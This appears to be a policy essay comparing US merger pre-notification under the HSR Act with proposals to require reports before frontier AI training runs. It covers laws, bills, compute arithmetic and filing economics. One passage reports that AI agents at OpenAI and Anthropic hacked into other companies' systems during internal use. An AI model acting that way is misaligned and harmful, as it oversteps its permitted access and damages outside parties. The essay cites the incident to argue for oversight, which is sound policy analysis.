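# Lessons from merger pre-notification for mandatory reporting before frontier AI training runs

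## What are merger pre-notification and frontier training runs?

Merger pre-notification is a legal duty to tell a competition agency about a merger before carrying it out. In the United States, the duty comes from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 (the HSR Act). Companies planning a deal above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ), then wait, usually 30 days, before closing. Reportable deals make up around 15–20% of American deal activity, according to an FTC analysis cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026).

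A frontier training run is a computation large enough to produce one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. Several proposals would require AI developers to send a government a notice, called a pre-training report, before they start such a run. As with merger filing, a public body would learn of a company's large plan while the plan can still change. The merger agencies have received merger notices since 1978, so there is a long record of how such a system works in practice.

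### Why Congress passed the HSR Act

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law, prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. For six decades, companies had no general duty to notify the government before merging. They could close a deal before the antitrust agencies had reviewed it or even knew about it, and the government then had to sue to break up the merged company.

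The standard example in the congressional debate was El Paso Natural Gas, the sole supplier of gas to customers in California. Pacific Northwest Pipeline, which had a line from New Mexico to the Pacific Northwest, wanted to sell its surplus gas in California, and El Paso bought the company. Baer (1996), then head of the FTC's competition bureau, said in a speech that DOJ challenged the purchase and won in the Supreme Court after seven years. The Court ordered El Paso to divest the pipeline company "without delay", but the divestiture took ten more years. According to the FTC's history of the Act, the case went to the Supreme Court eight times, and one estimate put El Paso's profit from the unlawful purchase at $10 million for each year it kept the company.

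Besides the delay, a court order often could not restore the acquired firm to what it had been. After closing, the buyer moves or dismisses the firm's managers, sells some of its assets and merges the rest into its own operations. Representative Peter Rodino, one of the Act's sponsors, compared untangling two merged firms to "trying to unscramble an omelet".

Baer reports that the government filed 167 merger challenges from 1956 to 1971 and sought a preliminary injunction, a court order that puts a deal on hold while the case proceeds, in only 50 of them. He infers that the agencies failed to detect close to 70% of the problematic mergers in time. That reads a little too much into the figures, since an agency may know of a deal and still choose not to seek an injunction, or lack the evidence for one. The evidence on remedies is stronger. The government eventually won about 90% of its merger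 cases in roughly that period, yet the economist Kenneth Elzinga, whose study Baer cites, judged the relief "unsuccessful" or "deficient" in 90% of the cases he examined. Only four had a good result, and in three of those the government had stopped the merger before it closed. Four cases are a small sample, but they fit the view that a merger is hard to undo once it has closed.

Congress could have required notice alone, which the FTC had already tried. From 1967 the FTC used its investigative powers to demand "special reports" 60 days before certain mergers, at first in food distribution and cement. In 1969 it extended the programme to any company under its jurisdiction with at least $250 million in assets or sales that was buying a firm with at least $10 million. It dropped the 60-day requirement in 1974. According to the FTC's history, none of these programmes required companies to delay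 their plans, and Baer treats this as the main defect. Staff who found out about a deal still had to gather evidence and prepare a case, while the merging companies had a strong incentive to answer slowly and close the deal quickly. AI policy could have the same gap if a government requires a report about a training run but doesn't require the developer to wait.

The HSR Act added the missing waiting period. President Ford signed it on 30 September 1976, saying it would let agencies sue before companies took "often irreversible steps" toward combining. The filing programme began on 5 September 1978, and companies reported 861 transactions in fiscal 1979, its first full year.

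### One deal, from signing to closing

Suppose Larch, a maker of industrial pumps, agrees on 1 June to buy a rival, Tern, for $900 million, well above the threshold for mandatory filing.

Each company must file its own form with both agencies. The Global Legal Post's *Law Over Borders Comparative Guide* (2026) allows ten business days for preparing the papers, so Larch and Tern finish theirs on 15 June. Larch pays a filing fee of $275,000, the 2026 rate for a deal of this size. Each company describes its business and submits certain internal documents about the deal, and an officer or someone of similar standing certifies that the filing is true, correct and complete. Each also swears that it intends in good faith to complete the transaction. The FTC's *What Is the Premerger Notification Program?* (2024) says this oath keeps the agencies from spending time on hypothetical deals. The agencies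 keep the filing confidential, with narrow exceptions such as its use in a legal proceeding.

The FTC's Premerger Notification Office then checks that the forms are in order. If something is missing, the waiting period may not start. If the forms are in order, it runs to 15 July, 30 days after the agencies received them. (The period is 15 days for some bankruptcy sales and for cash tender offers, where a buyer offers cash directly to shareholders.) Until then, Larch and Tern must keep operating as separate companies. They may plan how to combine their operations, but if Larch starts deciding how Tern competes for customers, it is gun jumping, which means taking control before the waiting period ends.

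Only one agency investigates each deal, so FTC and DOJ staff first decide which one. Antitrust lawyers call this allocation "clearance", a word also used when an agency lets a deal through. Say the FTC takes the pump merger. Collins (2026), in *The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process*, a set of teaching slides from Georgetown, puts the first contact from the investigating staff at seven to ten days after filing, when up to a third of the initial period has passed. The staff ask for business plans and customer lists. The companies may decline to provide them at this stage, but refusing makes a longer investigation almost certain. The staff then telephone the customers. The agencies give great weight to the views of water utilities that buy pumps from both Larch and Tern, who know whether they have another supplier. They give little weight to complaints from rival pump makers, who would gain if the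 merger pushed prices up.

The FTC has to decide by 15 July. If it lets the waiting period expire, or has already ended it early at the companies' request, Larch and Tern can close their deal. Most filers get this outcome. A federal court in Texas said in a February 2026 ruling, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, that 92% of reported deals prompt no investigation or further request.

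The FTC can also issue a second request, a demand for far more documents and data. The companies then cannot close until both have substantially complied and, usually, another 30 days have passed. Collins estimates that compliance takes roughly 8 to 38 weeks. The rule gives the companies a motive to cooperate that they lacked in the days of El Paso, because each week they withhold documents adds a week to their wait.

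Suppose Larch and Tern comply by 1 December, and the staff have concluded that the two are the only serious bidders for large municipal pumps. The FTC may still decide that the evidence is too weak and close the investigation. It may accept a settlement, such as one in which Larch sells Tern's municipal pump business to another manufacturer and keeps the rest. Or it may ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction. The FTC cannot forbid the deal itself at this point, so the companies are free to complete it when the waiting period ends unless a court stops them.

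Many disputes never reach a ruling, because companies sometimes drop a deal once they learn that a challenge is likely. Baer compares one such case with El Paso. In 1995 Questar, the exclusive transporter of natural gas to Salt Lake City, proposed to buy half of Kern River, the only possible alternative for customers there. FTC staff found evidence that the prospect of competition alone was already holding prices down. The Commission authorised an injunction suit, and the parties abandoned the deal. The case took months, while El Paso took 17 years. Baer chose this example to defend his own programme, but the facts of the two cases are similar enough to make the comparison fair.

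Either agency may still challenge the pump merger after it has gone through pre-notification and closed, although the Congressional Research Service describes challenges to completed mergers as rare. The agencies may also challenge deals too small to require a filing.

In the European Union, the European Commission itself must clear the deal, with or without conditions, or prohibit it at the end of an in-depth review (Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria, 2025, in *Merger Control 2025*). The parties may not carry out the deal until the Commission has declared it compatible with the common market (European Commission, 2021), so the suspension lasts as long as the review.

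### What a training run is

The AI models at issue in most proposals are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A new network's parameters are close to random, so its output is useless. Training means adjusting the parameters, and a training run is the computation that does this.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer collects a very large body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network is given a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training software measures the prediction's error, calculates how a small change in each parameter would have reduced it, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model has broad knowledge of language and much else, but it continues text and does not reliably follow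 instructions.

Later stages start from that model. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and a person, a program or another model scores the attempts. The software then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer can repeat these stages for months and make many different models from one pretrained base. Unlike a merger, which has a closing date, a training run has boundaries that depend partly on how the run is defined.

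All of these stages use computation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The total FLOP for a run measures the amount of work done and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

For pretraining, a rule of thumb gives the total:

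compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. Working back from the error to calculate corrections takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another 4 FLOP. The rule assumes that every parameter is used to process every token, and it leaves out some smaller computations.

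Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published both inputs. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 38 followed by 24 zeros, and it agrees with the total that Meta itself reported.

This calculation can be done before the run, because the developer must choose the model size and the amount of data to know how many chips to reserve and for how long. The total compute can also be estimated from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. For example, 16,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in real use would together perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and need about 69 days for a run of this size. An agency with both sets of numbers could check one estimate against the other.

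The estimate is still only a plan. A developer may stop early if the results are disappointing, or continue on more data if they are good. Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast than pretraining because the model generates much of its own training material during training, and the developer may continue as long as the scores keep rising.

### Matching the parts

AI proposals use compute as merger law uses deal value, to pick out which plans a company should report to an agency. The company knows either number in advance, and each roughly measures the size of the planned act. Neither measures harm. A $900 million purchase by a company in an unrelated trade may not affect competition, and a very large training run may yield a disappointing model.

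The match between closing a deal and starting a training run is weaker. A merger is hard to undo once it closes, but a developer that starts training on Monday can stop on Tuesday, delete the files and lose little more than the money spent on electricity and chips. The steps that are hard to reverse come later, once a capable model exists that someone could steal, or once the developer has published its parameters for anyone to download. So the argument that persuaded Congress in 1976 supports acting before an irreversible step, but it does not show that starting training is such a step. An early report does give the agency weeks or months of notice before anyone can use the model.

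Another difference is that the merger agencies review filings to enforce an existing law, section 7 of the Clayton Act, which defines what kind of merger is unlawful. An AI regulator would need a comparable standard before it could use pre-training reports for much more than keeping itself informed.

| Merger filing | Reporting before training | Role in the system |
|---|---|---|
| Deal | Training run | The planned act |
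| Deal value, in dollars | Compute, in FLOP | The size that decides whether the duty applies |
| Closing | Start of training | The step that may not come before the notice |
| Merger agency (FTC or DOJ) | AI regulator | The body that receives and reviews the notice |

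## What must AI developers report before training, and what has been proposed?

As of December 2026, American federal law does not require developers to notify the government before starting a training run. The European Union requires a notice, which may arrive before training or shortly after it begins. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 created an American reporting duty that covered planned runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, American lawmakers have mostly attached new duties to the release of a finished model.

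### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposed rule

Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security or public health. The company had to report its ongoing and planned training, how it protected the training process from intruders, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make it behave harmfully. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would have fallen below the general threshold.

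The order also required anyone with a computing cluster whose theoretical capacity exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second to report its location and computing power. A cluster at that limit, working at 40% of its theoretical speed, reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Commerce could therefore learn which companies were able to carry out a reportable run in about a month, even if they had not planned one yet.

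The order set no deadline for reporting before training began and required no waiting period. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that administers export controls, proposed a rule requiring quarterly notices. An American company would notify the Bureau if it was conducting a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned to start one within six months. The first-quarter notice, for example, would be due by 15 April. The Bureau would then send questions on the subjects in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The Bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies.

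If a developer decides in January to start a run on 1 May, its notice is due by 15 April, about two weeks before the start. If the Bureau sends questions on 20 April, the answers are due by 20 May, almost three weeks into the run. If the developer doesn't settle on the 1 May start until 20 April, its notice isn't due until 15 July. Such late decisions should be rare, because developers reserve chips months ahead. But even when a developer decides early, officials might not learn the details of a run until it is under way.

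These reports were meant to keep the government informed and involved no waiting period, like the FTC's special reports before the HSR Act. Commerce had less use for a delay than the FTC did, because neither the order nor the proposed rule gave it any power over the training run.

Both the order's reporting duty and the proposed rule rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about industries important to national defence. Opponents argued that the order stretched a wartime statute to cover ordinary software development, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order. Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before Commerce had finalised the proposed rule, which was meant to carry out the order. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for national security assessments of frontier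 models. It explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before deployment, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to put safeguards in place before they began training a covered model. These included the ability to shut the model down fully and promptly, and a written safety and security protocol, according to the bill's digest on LegiPlex, a legislation database. The version that passed the legislature also required developers to send the state attorney general a redacted copy of the protocol. An earlier draft, also on LegiPlex, let developers decide before training whether a model qualified for an exemption. No official had to approve the protocol, so developers would have waited only as long as their own preparations took. Still, the attorney general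 would have received a document before the run, which no current American statute is known to require.

### The European Union's two-week notice

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Systemic risk means risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The EU threshold is a tenth of the American figure, and training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the EU threshold. Under Article 52, the provider (the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or of learning that the model will meet it.

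The duty can arise before training starts, because it applies as soon as the provider knows that the model will cross the threshold. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, note that providers allocate computing power in advance and so can know whether a model will cross the threshold before training finishes. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 go further and say a provider should estimate the total computing power before it starts the large pretraining run.

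A provider can comply with all of these requirements and still notify the Commission after training begins. If it completes its estimate on 1 March and starts training on 5 March, the notice is due by 15 March. A developer that plans to use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not have to notify the Commission at the start. If the results are good and it decides to continue to 1.2 × 10²⁵, its two weeks run from that decision, well after training began. Article 52 is better described as requiring notice at a threshold than a pre-training report, though for the largest runs, which are never close to the threshold, the notice will usually come within a couple of weeks of when a pre-training report would.

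The notice also requires much less information than an HSR filing. The provider must include the information needed to show that its model meets the condition, and may argue that the model, despite its size, poses no systemic risk. Article 52 does not require internal planning documents or a forecast of the model's capabilities.

The provider can train without waiting for a reply, but it takes on further duties for the model, including evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, whereas merger filings stay confidential. The notice duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

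### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's second attempt, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A company therefore comes under the law when it starts its first such run, but it doesn't have to file anything then. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report on the model and its intended uses. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

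California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The state may therefore learn about a model's dangers before the model is released, but only after the developer has trained it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's structure, requiring published frameworks and a transparency report at deployment. Large developers must also file a statement of their identity and ownership with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, but the statement gives the state no information about any particular training run.

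Illinois also has a statute, SB 315, which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* calls closely related to the California and New York laws. The summary explains a federal bill of July 2026 that would have stopped states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not include notice before training, which is indirect evidence that Illinois does not require it either.

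The states set no requirements for the start of training partly for political reasons. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a period when OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models. It says the federal government later turned against state regulation, and it describes an emerging consensus on a more modest measure, under which developers write and publish safety frameworks. A framework applies to the whole company and can stay in place for years, so a legislature that relies on frameworks has less reason to ask about each run. A June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act takes the same approach in Congress. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), compares the draft with the state laws. The differences it identifies are in the definitions, such as whether the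 deaths or damage in a "catastrophic risk" must come from a single incident.

### Bills in Congress

The federal bill that most resembled merger review was the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced in December 2024. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Before deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer would have had to evaluate it for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and send the office the results with a written notice. The office could then open a review, which it had to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice, and could prohibit deployment. If it did, the developer could ask for a second review, also limited to 90 days.

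The bill's review process closely resembles HSR's, including a clock that starts only when the agency accepts the papers. However, developers faced review when they wanted to deploy, even though the bill's definition of a developer included someone "taking steps to initiate a training run". The closest the bill came to early warning was requiring large data centres to report their facilities, with the same capacity threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁰ operations per second. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

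The compulsory government testing in a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would also take place before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not endorse the bill but urged Congress to require that, before release, developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk. By then, supporters of regulation in both politics and industry were treating release as the natural checkpoint.

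The FRONTIER Act followed in July 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require all frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Large developers would also have to publish a framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. None of the nine sections in the summary from Trahan's office requires notice before training.

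The wording of the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), confirms how little it asks at the start of a run. A frontier developer is a company that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, which leaves out a company that is only planning its first one. A large developer's framework must explain how it decides whether to deploy a model and whether to use it internally. The decision to train is not on that list. The framework itself is due 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, or a year after enactment if that is later, so a newcomer could start and finish a two-month run before publishing anything. (The registry might still tell officials which established companies to watch.)

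Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two rival bills as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a change from the July FRONTIER Act. Trahan's revised bill relies on independent organisations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards.

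The MONITOR Act is stricter about release. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. A developer of an advanced model would need approval before releasing it, so the company would have to wait, but only after the model was finished. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, practice has moved some way from the June 2026 order, which rejected mandatory licensing.

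The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would apply earlier. Its sponsors are Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Their November outline promised safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the later draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Testing before internal deployment matters because a company can use a model for its own research long before it sells access.

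The draft would also allow CAISI, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, to make a company specify limits on its "inputs to the development of frontier models" and keep to them. These inputs include computing power, and a company that had to specify how much it would use next year would reveal something about its planned runs, even without reporting each one separately. On-site evaluators would probably also hear about a large run before it began. Of the three bills, this draft appears to come closest to advance notice. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

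Hashim and colleagues mention no pre-training report in any of the three bills. This omission is weaker evidence than the July text, since a short news comparison can easily leave out a reporting clause. But a duty to clear or announce each training run would be hard to overlook in an article about which bill is strongest. A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, dates from 18 September 2026. Mills reports that it contains mandatory requirements, unlike the June order, but it is unclear whether they include notice before training.

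### Researchers' proposals

Researchers had proposed advance notice before Biden's order. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society on 50 practices for leading AI labs. One practice was registering upcoming training runs above a certain size with a state body. On average, participants agreed with all 50 practices, including this one, so the result is weak evidence of how highly they would rank it against, say, outside audits. They were also judging what labs should do, which is easier to support than a legal duty with penalties.

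In the same year, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Regulation* to combine registration and reporting requirements with safety standards and ways to enforce them. Regulators would use the reports to see how companies develop frontier models. On this view, a filing is useful mainly because regulators can check it against a standard, which Biden's order lacked.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cloud providers, as well as developers, report large-scale use of compute for training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers also keep records and help verify what their customers report. A provider knows before training starts that a customer has reserved thousands of chips for three months, but it may not know what the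 customer will do with them, because the same chips can also serve a finished model to users. Some developers own their data centres, so they have no outside provider that could report their training. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a narrower requirement that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models that could assist malicious cyber activity.

The case for requiring a report before training, instead of relying on government tests before release, depends on how much can go wrong in between. Someone could steal the weights, or the developer could give the model risky work inside the company. Testing before internal deployment, as in the SAFE AI draft, would address part of the second problem. It would do less about theft, because copies of the partly trained model are saved throughout the run, and a regulator would need to check the developer's security before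 those copies are worth stealing. An early report also gives the agency time to find testers with the right expertise. But the developer cannot predict with much confidence what the model will be able to do, so the agency would have to prepare using a compute figure, a description of the plan and perhaps the previous model's record.

The table sorts the main instruments by what triggers each duty.

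| Instrument | Notice before training | Notice at a threshold | Review before release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Yes, planned runs above 10²⁶ operations | Clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second | No, test results reported only | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce proposed rule (2024) | Usually, in quarterly notices of runs planned within six months | Large clusters, also quarterly | No | Not final when the order ended |
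| California SB 1047 (2024) | Redacted safety protocol sent to the attorney general | No | No | Vetoed |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Sometimes, if the provider files promptly | Yes, within two weeks of meeting 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that the model will | No | In force |
| California SB 53 | No | No | No, published report only | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Large developers register | No, published report only | Takes effect January 2027 |
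| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | No | Large data centres | Yes, up to 90 days | Lapsed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | No | Large developers register | No, published report; outside assessors for the largest companies | Since revised |
| MONITOR Act | None reported | None reported | Yes, approval required | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | None reported, but possible limits on inputs | None reported | Yes, government testing, including before internal use | Discussion draft |

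## Does compulsory advance filing work better than the alternatives?

A government can police mergers without making companies file in advance. It can sue after a merger has closed, as American agencies often did before 1978. It can also let companies choose whether to file, while keeping the power to investigate unreported deals. *Enforcement of Merger Control* (Cosnita-Langlais, 2015) surveys the economics of both choices and treats each as a trade-off.

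### Reviewing a merger before or after it closes

The argument for early review is that a completed merger is hard to undo, as the El Paso case showed. But an agency that waits until after closing has better evidence, because its staff can check what happened to prices instead of having to predict what the two companies will do once they stop competing.

A hospital merger near Chicago illustrates both arguments. Evanston Northwestern Healthcare bought Highland Park Hospital in 2000, and the FTC sued in 2004. By then economists could measure how much the merged hospitals had raised their prices to insurers, which gave the FTC much stronger evidence than it could have had in 2000. The Commission ruled the merger unlawful in 2007, but it did not make Evanston sell the hospital, because a separation after seven years of integration would have been risky and expensive. Instead it imposed a much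 weaker remedy, ordering the hospitals to negotiate with insurers through separate teams.

Early review also leads to mistakes that are hard to correct. If an agency deters a harmless merger, the companies usually move on, and nobody finds out what the deal would have done. The opposite mistake is easier to correct, because an agency that wrongly lets a merger through can still sue later.

### What the HSR Act changed

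If advance filing gives the agencies better information, they should choose better cases. *Antimerger Policy under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act* (Eckbo and Wier, 1985) tested this on horizontal mergers (mergers between competitors) that the agencies had challenged, using the share prices of the merging companies' rivals. If a merger lets the industry raise its prices, rivals should benefit too, so their shares should rise when the companies announce the merger and fall when the government files a complaint. If the merger mainly makes the combined company more efficient, rivals face a tougher competitor, and their shares should move the opposite way.

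Eckbo and Wier found little evidence that the challenged mergers would have harmed competition and doubted that the Act had improved the agencies' choice of cases. They recommended letting all but the very largest mergers go ahead.

The method may be too weak to support that recommendation. Suppose a rival earns 5% of its profit in the affected market, and the merger would raise that profit by a fifth. Its total profit would rise by only 1%, and a share price can easily move that much on an ordinary day. Rivals' shares can also rise for reasons other than reduced competition, such as investors realising that other companies in the industry could save money by merging too. A merger can both reduce competition and reveal such savings, and share prices would not separate the two effects.

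The test also doesn't measure much of what Congress wanted. Even if the agencies were no better at choosing which mergers to challenge after 1978 than before, the Act let them intervene before closing, when a remedy is more likely to work. Eckbo and Wier's result is therefore a reason to doubt that more information automatically leads to better decisions, but it is weak evidence against the waiting period.

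Advance filing might also discourage companies from proposing harmful mergers. *The Deterrence Effects of US Merger Policy Instruments* (Joseph Clougherty and Jo Seldeslachts, 2013) examined this using the agencies' annual reports from 1986 to 1999. In industries where the agencies had challenged a larger share of notified deals, companies later proposed fewer horizontal mergers. A higher rate of investigation had only a slight effect. All these industries were already subject to the HSR Act, so the study measures the deterrent effect of challenges, not of the filing duty. The 2001 increase in the filing threshold is a closer test of the duty itself, and the economist Thomas Wollmann found that horizontal mergers became more common among newly exempt deals.

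The deterrence result suggests that a report alone would not change AI developers' plans much. Companies seem to have responded to the chance that an agency would act against them, and Biden's order gave Commerce no power to act against a training run.

### What can be undone in AI development

The steps that are hard to reverse come after training starts, and they happen at different times.

A model can be worth stealing before its training run ends, because a copy saved late in pretraining is nearly as capable as the finished base model. In the 69-day run described earlier, a thief who broke in on day 55 might get most of the finished model's capability, and no court order could recover every copy.

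Internal use often comes next. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A developer can shut down an agent in minutes but cannot undo the break-in. This is an argument for checking a model before it gets internet access in internal testing, which may be months after training starts.

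A model's release is sometimes easier to reverse than a merger, because most leading American models are hosted, so users send requests to the developer's computers and never receive the weights. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled all access to both late that evening (Kahn, 2026). The worldwide withdrawal took hours, whereas El Paso kept its pipeline for 17 years. The government relaxed the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026).

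Withdrawing a model stops future use, but users keep whatever they have already made with it, including any attack code. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw it at all. The reasoning behind the HSR Act therefore supports a compulsory wait before publishing weights much more strongly than a wait before training starts.

### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

An agency reviewing a planned training run has a harder prediction to make than the FTC, because there is no model to test before training. In the pump merger, Larch and Tern are existing companies, and FTC staff can interview their customers.

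Developers can forecast one number quite well. It is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss tends to follow a scaling law, a formula that relates it to training compute C:

loss = aC⁻ᵇ + c

Here c is the error that more compute would not remove. A developer estimates a, b and c from small training runs. If b is 0.05, using ten times as much compute reduces the first term by about 11%. OpenAI said in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute.

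However, loss is a poor guide to the abilities regulators want to know about, such as breaking into a computer network. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 11% of attacks, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 60%. A small error in the forecast for each step can therefore cause a large error in the forecast for the whole attack.

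OpenAI's report shows mixed results in predicting GPT-4's abilities. OpenAI predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems, using models trained with up to a thousandth of the compute. But GPT-4 did much better on another test, where larger models had been doing worse. OpenAI also had full access to its own methods and earlier models, while an agency would know less. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add uncertainty, since the developer may not have settled on them when pretraining begins.

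Prohibiting a run because of the model's expected abilities would therefore often be a mistake. This objection is weaker against a duty to report, because an agency can line up testers and check security with only a rough idea of the model's likely capabilities.

### Voluntary filing in the United Kingdom

In the UK, companies may complete a merger without telling the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). If the deal falls within its jurisdiction, the CMA can open an investigation up to four months after the deal has closed and become public. It can order the companies to keep their businesses separate while it investigates, and can make the buyer sell what it bought.

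Facebook, now Meta, took that risk when it bought Giphy, a library of animated images, in 2020. The CMA investigated after the deal closed and, following an appeal, issued a final order in 2022 requiring Meta to sell Giphy. Meta had reportedly paid $315 million and sold it for $53 million. A buyer that expects the CMA to object therefore has a reason to file before closing, while one whose deal is plainly harmless can avoid the expense of filing. If companies respond to these incentives, the CMA receives filings for the risky deals and few of the others.

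*Compulsory or voluntary pre-merger notification?* (Choe and Shekhar, 2010) models these incentives. Under some conditions, the model has an equilibrium in which companies file only some of the time and the regulator investigates only some unfiled mergers. If companies filed every risky deal, the regulator would have no reason to investigate unfiled ones. Companies with risky deals would then stop filing, and the regulator would have to start investigating again.

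A simplified example with invented numbers shows where this can settle. Suppose a harmful merger is worth £100 million to the companies if nobody reviews it, and £60 million if they file and accept conditions. If they don't file and the regulator catches them, they lose £40 million. Let q be the chance that the regulator investigates an unfiled deal. Filing and not filing are equally attractive when

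100(1 − q) − 40q = 60

so q is about 0.29. Now suppose that catching a harmful merger is worth 20 times the cost of an investigation. Investigating unfiled deals is then worthwhile only if at least 5% of them are harmful. With 100 deals, 10 of them harmful, this balance occurs when about five of the harmful deals are filed and the other 95 deals are not.

The regulator in this example handles about 32 cases (five filings and 27 investigations), compared with 100 filings under a compulsory system, but three or four of the 10 harmful mergers escape review. Choe and Shekhar conclude that voluntary filing may achieve similar objectives to compulsory filing at lower cost to both the regulator and the merging firms. Their tests on Australian mergers supported some of the model's predictions, but they describe these tests as exploratory.

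How often the regulator must investigate depends heavily on the penalty. If the companies in the example were still £40 million better off after being caught, the regulator would need to investigate two-thirds of unfiled deals to make filing worthwhile. *Optimal pre-merger notification mechanisms*, a World Bank paper, finds that when there is a limit on fines for failing to file, the best system is a mixed one, with voluntary filing for small deals and compulsory filing for large ones.

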